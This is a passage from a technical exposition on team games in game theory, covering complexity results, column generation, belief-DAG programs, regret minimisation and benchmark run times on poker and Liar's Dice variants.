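5. The first team also loses 1 if its first member sets the last variable to false.

The second team can always copy the first team's lottery. The bonuses then cancel on average, and the fines are set so that they never help the first team, so the first team gets at most 0. It reaches 0 only by playing satisfying settings that make the last variable true. If one of these isn't the last satisfying setting in dictionary order, the second team can switch to the last one and collect a higher bonus. The value is therefore 0 if the answer to Last-SAT is "yes" and negative otherwise.

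For (not x or not y), the bonuses are 4 for x and 2 for y. The first team's best setting is 10. With this setting it loses 1 whenever its first member sees y, so the value is −1/2. If it tries 01 to avoid this loss, the second team can play 10, and the first team gets −1.

### Two teams without shared randomness

Under independent play, the first team fixes its probabilities and the second team then replies, so the question has the form "is there an x such that for every y ...?", as do the standard Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems. The first team's rounded probabilities are a short proof of a "yes" answer, which the verifier checks by using the oracle to find the second team's best reply.

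The lower bound starts from a formula with two groups of variables, X and Y. The formula is true if at least one of its terms, such as (x and not y and z), is true. The problem is to decide whether some setting of X makes the formula true for every setting of Y. In the game, chance selects variables in X for three members of the first team to set, and variables in Y for three members of the second team. A team whose members contradict each other receives a large penalty, and the first team gets a payoff of 1 if the answers make a term true.

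The fine forces independent teammates to play pure strategies. A member who sometimes gives a different answer can't coordinate the change with the others, and the expected fine outweighs any gain. The first team can therefore guarantee a positive payoff only by choosing a single setting of X that works for every Y. With a shared coin, the members could switch between settings together and avoid the fine, so this proof doesn't apply to correlated play.

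Carminati and colleagues also remove the chance move. Instead, a new member of the first team picks one of the M possible combinations of questions, and a new opponent tries to guess it. The first team loses N(M − 1) if the guess is right and gains N otherwise, where N is large. If the opponent guesses the most likely combination, which has probability p, the first team's expected payoff from the guess is N(1 − Mp). This is negative unless all combinations are equally likely.

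In this version, everything the first team forgets results from its own actions, so the team has A-loss recall. The question is still Σ₂ᴾ-hard under independent play. Under correlated play, splitting the first team's information sets would turn the team into a player with perfect recall, which would put the question in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short, checkable proof.

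Even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be this hard without shared randomness. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether a game of imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, up to an exponentially small error. The hardness holds even for two-player zero-sum games where one player has perfect recall.

### Teams that may not randomise

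Pure strategies are easier to verify and explain than randomised ones, and some teams have no secure way to share a random draw. Li and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find the best guarantee a pure strategy can give. The table compares their results with those for randomised play in games with chance moves. "One player" means a player with perfect recall. The results for independent play allow an exponentially small error.

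| Side seeking a guarantee | Other side | Pure | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one player | one player | NP-complete | P | P |
| team | one player | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| one player | team | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| team | team | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |

Li and colleagues prove the hardness of the pure problem in the first row by reduction from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. In an example with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 7, chance draws one of the numbers, and the player sees it and decides whether to keep it. The opponent, who has seen neither the number nor the decision, picks one of two payment rules. Under the first rule, the player gets three times the number if they keep it and nothing otherwise. Under the second, they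 get 14 minus what the first rule would give them.

If the numbers in the player's "keep" plan add up to s, the expected payoffs are s and 14 − s. A pure strategy guarantees 7 only if s = 7, but no selection from 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7, so the best pure guarantee is 6. A player who keeps each number with probability 1/2 guarantees 7 without having to work out whether any selection adds up to 7.

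In the third row, the player seeking a guarantee may even have perfect information. Li and colleagues use a game in which this player lays the first row of a tiled board and each of two opposing teammates names the tile on one square of the full board. The player has a good strategy if and only if some legal first row can't be extended to a legal board.

Without chance moves, a pure strategy and a pure reply produce a single path through the tree. The opposing side can plan for that path alone, so its lack of information makes no difference. The problem restricted to pure strategies is then NP-complete for a team, and the linear-time method for one player still works when the other side is a team.

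### Measuring what teammates don't share

These classifications describe the worst case over all games, including games in which teammates know very different things. Carminati and colleagues measure this difference by a number k, the information complexity, which they define in several steps:

- An information set J remembers an earlier set I if every path to J passes through I and takes the same action there.
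- The last information sets at a node are those of the team's sets on the path to it, including the node's own set, that no later team set on the path remembers.
- Two nodes at the same depth are linked if one of the team's information sets contains both of them, or contains a descendant of each. A public state is a group of nodes joined by chains of such links.
- For each public state, count the different last information sets at its nodes. The largest count for either side is k.

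In the bit-signalling game, the two nodes in B0 form a public state. Teammate 1 has seen bit 0 at one node and bit 1 at the other, and neither A0 nor A1 is remembered at B0. The last information sets are A0, A1 and B0, so k = 3. In the four-clause game, the four nodes in X give four clause sets, and X itself is the fifth last information set, so k = 5. If k = 1, the teammates always have the same information and the coordinator has perfect recall.

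In card games, k can be far smaller than the game tree. A player in Texas Hold'em can hold 1,326 pairs of private cards, so if four players form two teams of two, k is at most 2 × 1,326 = 2,652. Even the two-player no-limit version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ leaves.

The algorithms in the next section take time roughly proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by (b + 1)^(k+1), where b is the largest number of actions at any information set. For any fixed k, this is polynomial. But even when k is small compared with the tree, the bound can still be too large to be practical. With k = 2,652 and only two actions per decision, it exceeds 10^1265.

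### Why the number of actions matters

The dependence on b is a serious limitation because the exponent of b grows with k. A better algorithm would run in time f(k) multiplied by a power of the tree's size, where f could grow extremely fast but the power would be the same for every k. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

Carminati and colleagues show that team games probably have no such algorithm, even without an opponent. They start from the k-clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. Given a graph, they construct the following game:

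1. Chance draws two numbers i and j independently, each from 1 to k.
2. Teammate 1 sees only i and names a vertex.
3. Teammate 2 sees only j and names a vertex.
4. If i = j, the team wins if both named the same vertex. If i ≠ j, it wins if an edge joins the two vertices.

If the graph has a k-clique, the teammates can number the clique's vertices from 1 to k and always win by each naming the vertex whose number they draw. Conversely, if a pure plan always wins, both teammates must use the same numbering, because they win when i = j. Every two of the k numbered vertices must also be joined, because the teammates win on the other draws. The value is therefore 1 if and only if the graph has a k-clique.

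For example, let k = 3 and let the graph be a square, which contains no triangle. If we colour its corners alternately black and white, a winning pair of answers has equal colours when i = j and different colours when i ≠ j. The team therefore can't do better than in the equal-or-different game with bits, so it wins for at most seven of the nine draws.

The game has only 2k information sets, so its information complexity is at most 2k. The graph's size appears only in the number of actions. A fixed-parameter algorithm for team games would therefore give one for k-clique. Most complexity theorists doubt that one exists, an assumption they write as FPT ≠ W[1]. The reduction relies on teammates not seeing each other's choices. If all members always know which actions their team has taken, Carminati and colleagues can replace each large choice with a series of two-way choices without increasing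 k, which removes b from the exponential part of the bound.

A second lower bound applies even when b is a small constant. Carminati and colleagues use a variant of the two-prover game for 3-SAT in which the teammate who sees the variable moves first, so that k equals the number of variables n. An algorithm that ran in time 2^o(k) times a polynomial, where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k, would solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n). The Exponential Time Hypothesis rules this out, so the bound holds if the hypothesis is true.

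For games with few actions per decision, it is therefore unclear whether the running time must grow exponentially with k. The k-clique bound is unaffected. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], but its failure doesn't imply FPT = W[1].

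## Solving a team game anyway: column generation and belief-based programs

Two kinds of algorithm find exact team correlated equilibria in games that fail the easy tests. Column generation starts with a short list of joint plans and adds more as needed, but finding the right plan to add is NP-hard. Belief-based programs describe the team's whole strategy polytope, but become too large when teammates can hold many different pieces of private information.

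### Column generation

The program that lists every joint plan is correct but far too long, although some optimal lottery uses only a few of the plans. Celli and Gatti therefore start with one plan and add others only when they improve the result. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Solve the linear program for the plans listed so far. This gives the best lottery over those plans and its guaranteed payoff L.
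2. Solve the dual program, which gives the opponent's best strategy y against the listed plans.
3. Search all the team's joint plans for the best reply to y, and let U be its payoff. If U is higher than L, add this plan to the list and repeat. If U equals L, stop.

The algorithm's first plan is the team's best reply to an opponent who picks every action with equal probability. In the bit-signalling game, the algorithm then needs only two of the sixteen joint plans.

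| Listed plans | Best lottery | L | Opponent's strategy y | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | none | guess by coin toss | 0 |
| announce the truth, repeat it | this plan every time | −1 | repeat the announcement | +1 |
| the same, and announce the opposite, invert it | each plan half the time | 0 | guess by coin toss | 0 |

The value of the game always lies between L and U, so the algorithm can stop early and still give a guarantee. The value is at least L because the team can play the current lottery. It is at most U because the opponent can play y, and no joint plan, and so no lottery over plans, earns more than U against y. L never falls as the list grows, but U can rise, so the algorithm should keep the lowest U found so far. In the table, the value must lie between −1 and 0 once the list contains a single plan, because the coin-tossing opponent has already given an upper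 bound of 0.

The algorithm always finishes because the team has finitely many plans, but Zhang and Sandholm point out that nobody has proved a polynomial bound on the number of rounds.

### The search for a better plan

The two linear programs stay small, with one unknown or constraint for each listed plan and each of the opponent's sequences. The search in step 3 is the NP-hard part. Once y is fixed, the opponent behaves like a chance move with known probabilities, so the search is a team game without an opponent. The four-clause game has no opponent to begin with, so the first search solves it.

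Celli and Gatti carry out the search with an integer program. Each teammate i has ordinary sequence weights rᵢ, and each leaf z has an unknown x(z) that must be 0 or 1:

maximise Σ u(z) p(z) y(z) x(z) subject to x(z) ≤ rᵢ(σᵢ(z)) for every leaf z and teammate i,

together with the sequence-form equations for each teammate. Here σᵢ(z) is teammate i's sequence at z. If all payoffs are first raised by a constant so that none is negative, the program counts a leaf exactly when every teammate's plan leads there.

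Approximate searches have poor worst-case guarantees too. Celli and Gatti prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction (7/8)^h of the best reply's payoff in games up to 3h moves deep. At a depth of 15, this is about 51 per cent. The integer programs were still fast on their random three-player games, and the whole algorithm solved games with more than 2,000 leaves within an hour.

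An unfinished search is still useful. Any plan that earns more than L against y is worth adding, even if it isn't the best. Integer-programming solvers also maintain an upper bound on the best payoff during the search, and this bound can replace U. The team needs a completed search only to prove that its lottery is optimal.

### Faster searches

Later algorithms mostly save time by requiring fewer unknowns to be whole numbers. *Ex ante coordination and collusion* (2018) uses whole-number unknowns for the sequences of all but one teammate, because ordinary sequence weights are enough for the last teammate once the others' plans are fixed. In the game with ten variables and 180 clauses, Celli and Gatti's program has 720 whole-number unknowns, one per leaf, while teammate 2 has only 21 sequences.

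*Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) applies the same idea to the list of plans. In each entry, one teammate may randomise, using a full set of sequence weights, while the others follow pure plans, so one entry can replace many joint plans. There are infinitely many possible entries, but the algorithm finishes after finitely many rounds. The search for a new entry multiplies different teammates' weights, and the paper represents these products exactly with linear constraints. It also adds constraints that link the products to one another, which leaves the solver fewer candidates to examine. The paper reports that the algorithm runs several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones in large games.

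*Faster Algorithms* (2021) bases the search on the pair equations. In the four-clause game, those equations allowed a false solution in which teammate 2 set each variable to true with weight ½. If we require teammate 2's own four weights to be 0 or 1, they describe one actual setting of x and y, and the pair equations force every other weight to agree with it. The program's optimum then falls from 1 to the correct 3/4.

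### A coordinator who sees only public information

Belief-based programs avoid the search by giving the team a different coordinator. The coordinator in the earlier sections sees each teammate's private information and then forgets it, while the new one knows only what the whole team knows.

Such a coordinator doesn't know which information set a teammate is in, so they issue a prescription, which names one action for every information set the teammate might be in. The teammate then plays the action for the information set they are actually in. In a poker example from Carminati and colleagues, the coordinator sees the bets but no private cards, and prescribes an action for each card a teammate could hold. When the teammate bets, the coordinator can rule out every card for which they prescribed a different action.

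The nodes that the coordinator still considers possible form a belief. After each prescription, the belief changes in two steps:

1. From every node in the belief, follow the prescribed action if the team moves there, or every possible action if chance or the other side moves.
2. Link the resulting nodes by the rule that defined public states in the previous section. Each connected group is a possible new belief, and the coordinator learns which group contains the true node.

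The coordinator remembers all their prescriptions and observations, so they have perfect recall. They can also pass on private information without seeing it. In the bit-signalling game, a coordinator who prescribed "announce the true bit" and hears 0 knows the bit is 0.

The teammates can play without a real coordinator if they draw the coordinator's complete plan before play and each work out the current prescription from public events. Carminati and colleagues prove that the pure strategies of this "belief game" correspond one to one with the team's joint plans and have the same payoffs. They trace the technique to 2013 work by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis on cooperative control problems.

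### The four-clause game solved with beliefs

After chance picks a clause, the coordinator considers all four clauses possible. A prescription specifies which variable teammate 1 should name for each clause, so there are 2⁴ = 16 prescriptions. Let S be the set of clauses for which teammate 1 should name x. The coordinator's new belief is S if they hear x and the set of remaining clauses if they hear y. The coordinator then prescribes a setting for the named variable, which applies to every clause in the belief.

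For example, let S contain (x or y) and (x or not y). On hearing x, the coordinator sets it to true and wins on both clauses. On hearing y, the remaining clauses are (not x or y) and (not x or not y), and either value of y wins on exactly one. The prescription therefore wins on three of the four clauses. The other prescriptions give the following results.

| Clauses for which teammate 1 names x | Number of prescriptions | Clauses won with the best settings |
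|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 |
| any one | 4 | 3 |
| two that contain the same variable with the same sign | 4 | 3 |
| (x or y) and (not x or not y), or the other two | 2 | 2 |
| any three | 4 | 3 |
| all four | 1 | 2 |

No prescription wins on all four clauses, so the value is 3/4.

The linear program uses the same kind of equations as the sequence form. Let w(S) be the weight of the first prescription, and let t(S) and f(S) be the weights of hearing x with belief S and then setting it to true or false. The equations are

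Σ w(S) = 1 and t(S) + f(S) = w(S) for every nonempty S,

with similar equations for y. The leaf weight for a given clause, the name x and the setting "true" is the sum of t(S) over all sets S that contain the clause. There are 16 weights for first prescriptions and two for each of the 30 later beliefs, 76 in total.

These equations exclude the false solution that the pair equations allowed, because no first prescription wins on more than three clauses.

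The drawback of the belief-based program is the number of prescriptions, which doubles with each additional clause. In the game with 180 clauses, teammate 1's first belief would have 2¹⁸⁰ prescriptions. The program's exponential size reflects the same NP-hardness as the search for a plan in column generation.

### Merging equal beliefs

When the belief game is written as a tree, it has a separate decision point for every history of prescriptions and observations. But the team's remaining options depend only on which nodes are still possible, so histories that end in the same belief can share one decision point. Merging these decision points gives the team belief DAG, a directed acyclic graph (a network of arrows without cycles).

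Suppose the bit-signalling game restarts whenever the drawn bit, the announcement and both guesses are all 0, and ends otherwise. The coordinator can reach a restart by prescribing either "announce the true bit" or "always announce 0", followed by a guess of 0. After 20 restarts, the tree has 2²⁰ (over a million) copies of the same situation for the team, while the DAG has only one, because the coordinator knows the exact state of the game after each restart.

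At a merged belief B, the flow equation is

Σ (weights of the prescriptions that lead to B) = Σ (weights of the prescriptions available at B).

Adding up parent weights failed at teammate 2's information set B0, where a single plan could give both parents weight 1. In the DAG, at most one of a belief's incoming weights is 1 under any pure plan, because two histories that lead to the same belief must differ in some earlier prescription, and a pure plan makes only one choice at that point.

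The algorithm builds the DAG directly from the game tree, without writing out the belief game, and checks whether each belief already exists before creating it. Carminati and colleagues compared the sizes of these representations on Liar's Dice, in which players make rising claims about their hidden dice. With two teams of three players and two-sided dice, the original tree has 524,225 nodes and the belief game has about 5.9 billion. The two teams' DAGs have about 848,000 edges in total.

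### How large the programs can get

Each team's DAG has at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) edges, where |H| is the number of nodes in the original game tree, including leaves. As in the previous section, b is the largest number of actions and k is the information complexity.

The factor (b + 1)^k comes from counting what a pure plan can do at the k information sets that matter in a public state. The plan either doesn't reach a set, or reaches it and takes one of b actions. These choices determine both the belief and the prescription. The remaining factors account for the edges from each prescription to the next beliefs.

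The bound can be very loose. For the four-clause game, |H| = 29, b = 2 and k = 5, so the bound is 29 × 3⁶ = 21,141, although 76 weights are enough. Merging removes the tree's depth d from the exponent; without it, the corresponding bound is b^(2kd+d) nodes.

Zhang and Sandholm had already found a closely related linear program in 2022 by a different method. They use a tree decomposition, which divides the game tree into overlapping "bags" that are themselves connected in a tree. Each bag contains a public state and the children of its nodes. For each bag, the program lists every pattern of 0s and 1s that a pure plan can produce on its nodes and gives each pattern a weight. The weights in neighbouring bags must imply the same lottery over patterns on the nodes they share. Because the bags are connected in a tree, these local lotteries always fit together into a lottery over complete plans.

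The program has O(N W^(w+1)) nonzero coefficients in its constraints. The O means "up to a constant factor", and the other symbols are as follows:

- N is the number of nodes in the game tree, the same as |H|.
- W is the treewidth of the decomposition, which is the number of nodes in the largest bag minus one.
- w is the reachable width, the largest number of nodes in one public state that a single pure plan leaves possible.

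In the four-clause game, the largest bags have twelve nodes, so W = 11. Every plan leaves all four clauses possible after the chance move, so w = 4. For a team with perfect recall, merging redundant nodes gives w = 1.

W can be much larger than w. In the family of games described earlier, where teammate 1 has m actions and each teammate has two types, W is 6m − 1 but w is always 2. Zhang and Sandholm also give a tighter bound for games such as poker, where all actions are public. With n players per team and t possible private hands per player, the program's size is at most 2^O(nt) N.

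The DAG can be much smaller than this program, because it separates nodes that become distinguishable under a particular plan. If two nodes are linked only through a third, and the prescriptions so far rule out the third, the DAG puts the first two in separate beliefs, while the tree decomposition keeps them in the same bag. In one example by Carminati and colleagues, the DAG has about 1,000 edges, and the version based on public states has 30 million. The DAG also handles A-loss recall without splitting information sets first.

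### Replacing the linear-program solver

A solver can compute an equilibrium from the DAG's flow equations, just as it can from the sequence form. Regret minimisation, in which both sides play the game repeatedly and adjust their strategies after each round, is usually faster. A side's regret after T rounds is the extra total payoff it would have received by playing the best fixed strategy throughout.

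Let R₁ and R₂ be the two sides' regrets, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies. Adding the two definitions and dividing by T gives

max u(x, ȳ) − min u(x̄, y) = (R₁ + R₂) / T,

where the maximum is over x in X and the minimum over y in Y. The left-hand side is the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the value, as in column generation. With a suitable learning rule, regret grows no faster than √T, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

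Carminati and colleagues adapt counterfactual regret minimisation to the DAG, with a separate learning rule at each belief. In each round, the algorithm passes down the graph, adding up the weight that arrives at each belief and dividing it among the prescriptions. It then passes back up to work out how well each prescription did. A round takes time proportional to the number of edges. After T rounds, the error is at most a constant times

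|H| √(k log b / T).

The exponential factor (b + 1)^k thus affects the amount of computation in each round but not the number of rounds. However, convergence is slow in the worst case, where ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds.

### Run times

In their May 2026 paper, Carminati and colleagues compare regret minimisation on the DAG with column generation. Their baseline is the 2021 algorithm based on pair equations, with refinements from *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022). All runs used a 64-core AMD EPYC 7282 processor, with limits of four threads, 60 GB of memory and six hours per game. Regret minimisation used only one thread, while column generation relied on the commercial solver Gurobi, which could use all four.

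The table gives the time each method took to reach an error below 10⁻⁴ times the game's payoff range. In every row, two teammates face one opponent. Leduc poker is a small poker game with two betting rounds and one public card.

| Game | Tree nodes | k | Building the DAG | Regret minimisation | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 6 ranks | 3,001 | 12 | 1.03 s | 0.12 s | 0.14 s |
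| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 6 s | 32.36 s | 0.32 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.39 s |
| Leduc poker, 1 bet, 3 ranks, 3 suits | 12,688 | 6 | 0.49 s | 0.05 s | 45.96 s |
| Leduc poker, 1 bet, 5 ranks, 3 suits | 98,606 | 10 | 16.03 s | 4.94 s | 28 min 13 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 bets, 2 ranks, 3 suits | 1,299,005 | 4 | 18.02 s | 24.86 s | over 6 h |
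| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 1 min 3 s | 1 min 28 s | 3 h 19 min |

Kuhn poker with twelve ranks has a small tree but a high k of 24, because each of the two teammates may hold any of twelve cards. The team's DAG has 6,711 edges with four ranks, 336,944 with six and about 15.6 million with eight. At the same rate of growth, twelve ranks would need more than 30 billion. Column generation never builds this graph. The team has only 96 information sets, so each search for a new plan is a fairly small integer program.

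The largest Leduc game is the opposite case. With up to five bets per round, its tree has 1.3 million nodes, but each of the two teammates can hold only two card ranks and suits don't affect play, so k = 4. The DAG has about three edges for every node of the tree. Column generation has to search plans that cover 99,168 information sets, and it did not finish in six hours. The belief method took 25 seconds, or about 43 seconds including the time to build the DAG.

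Zhang and colleagues had already published the same run times for both methods in the 2023 conference version of *Team Belief DAG*. They also timed Zhang and Sandholm's linear program, which took roughly 3 to 50 times as long as regret minimisation on all but the smallest games. The comparison somewhat favours regret minimisation, because the linear-program solver runs to a higher target precision.

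Earlier running times show how quickly the methods improved. For the Leduc game with one bet, three ranks and three suits, Zhang and Sandholm listed 1 hour 22 minutes for the 2020 column-generation algorithm, 2 minutes 23 seconds for the 2021 one, and 0.49 seconds for their own program. The three groups used different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

### Choosing a method

The main thing to estimate is k. In a card game with public actions, it is at most the number of teammates multiplied by the number of private hands each can hold. In the experiments, the belief method was at least as fast in every three-player game with k up to 10, even counting the time to build the DAG. Column generation was faster when k was 12 or more. This threshold is only a rough guide, because all the games with k of 12 or more were versions of Kuhn poker, which has very short betting. These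 games don't show how column generation performs when both k and the number of information sets are large.

If k is near the threshold, it makes sense to start building the DAG and stop if it reaches a memory limit. The attempt takes little time compared with the hours that column generation can take on a large tree.

When both sides are teams, the belief method is the simpler choice. Each team gets its own DAG, and the algorithm is otherwise unchanged. The method reached an error of 10⁻⁴ in 4.26 seconds on the six-player Liar's Dice game. Column generation would need a list of plans for each side and an NP-hard search to extend each list. The baseline program handles only three players.

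The form of the solution may also matter. Column generation returns a list of complete plans with probabilities, which teammates can memorise or write down. The belief method returns weights for prescriptions, and to play them the teammates need a shared random seed so that they all make the same draws and follow the same imagined coordinator.

If a game is too large for either method to solve, column generation is still worth running because it produces a playable lottery after the first round, and each further search can tighten the bounds on the value. The belief method produces nothing unless the whole DAG fits in memory.
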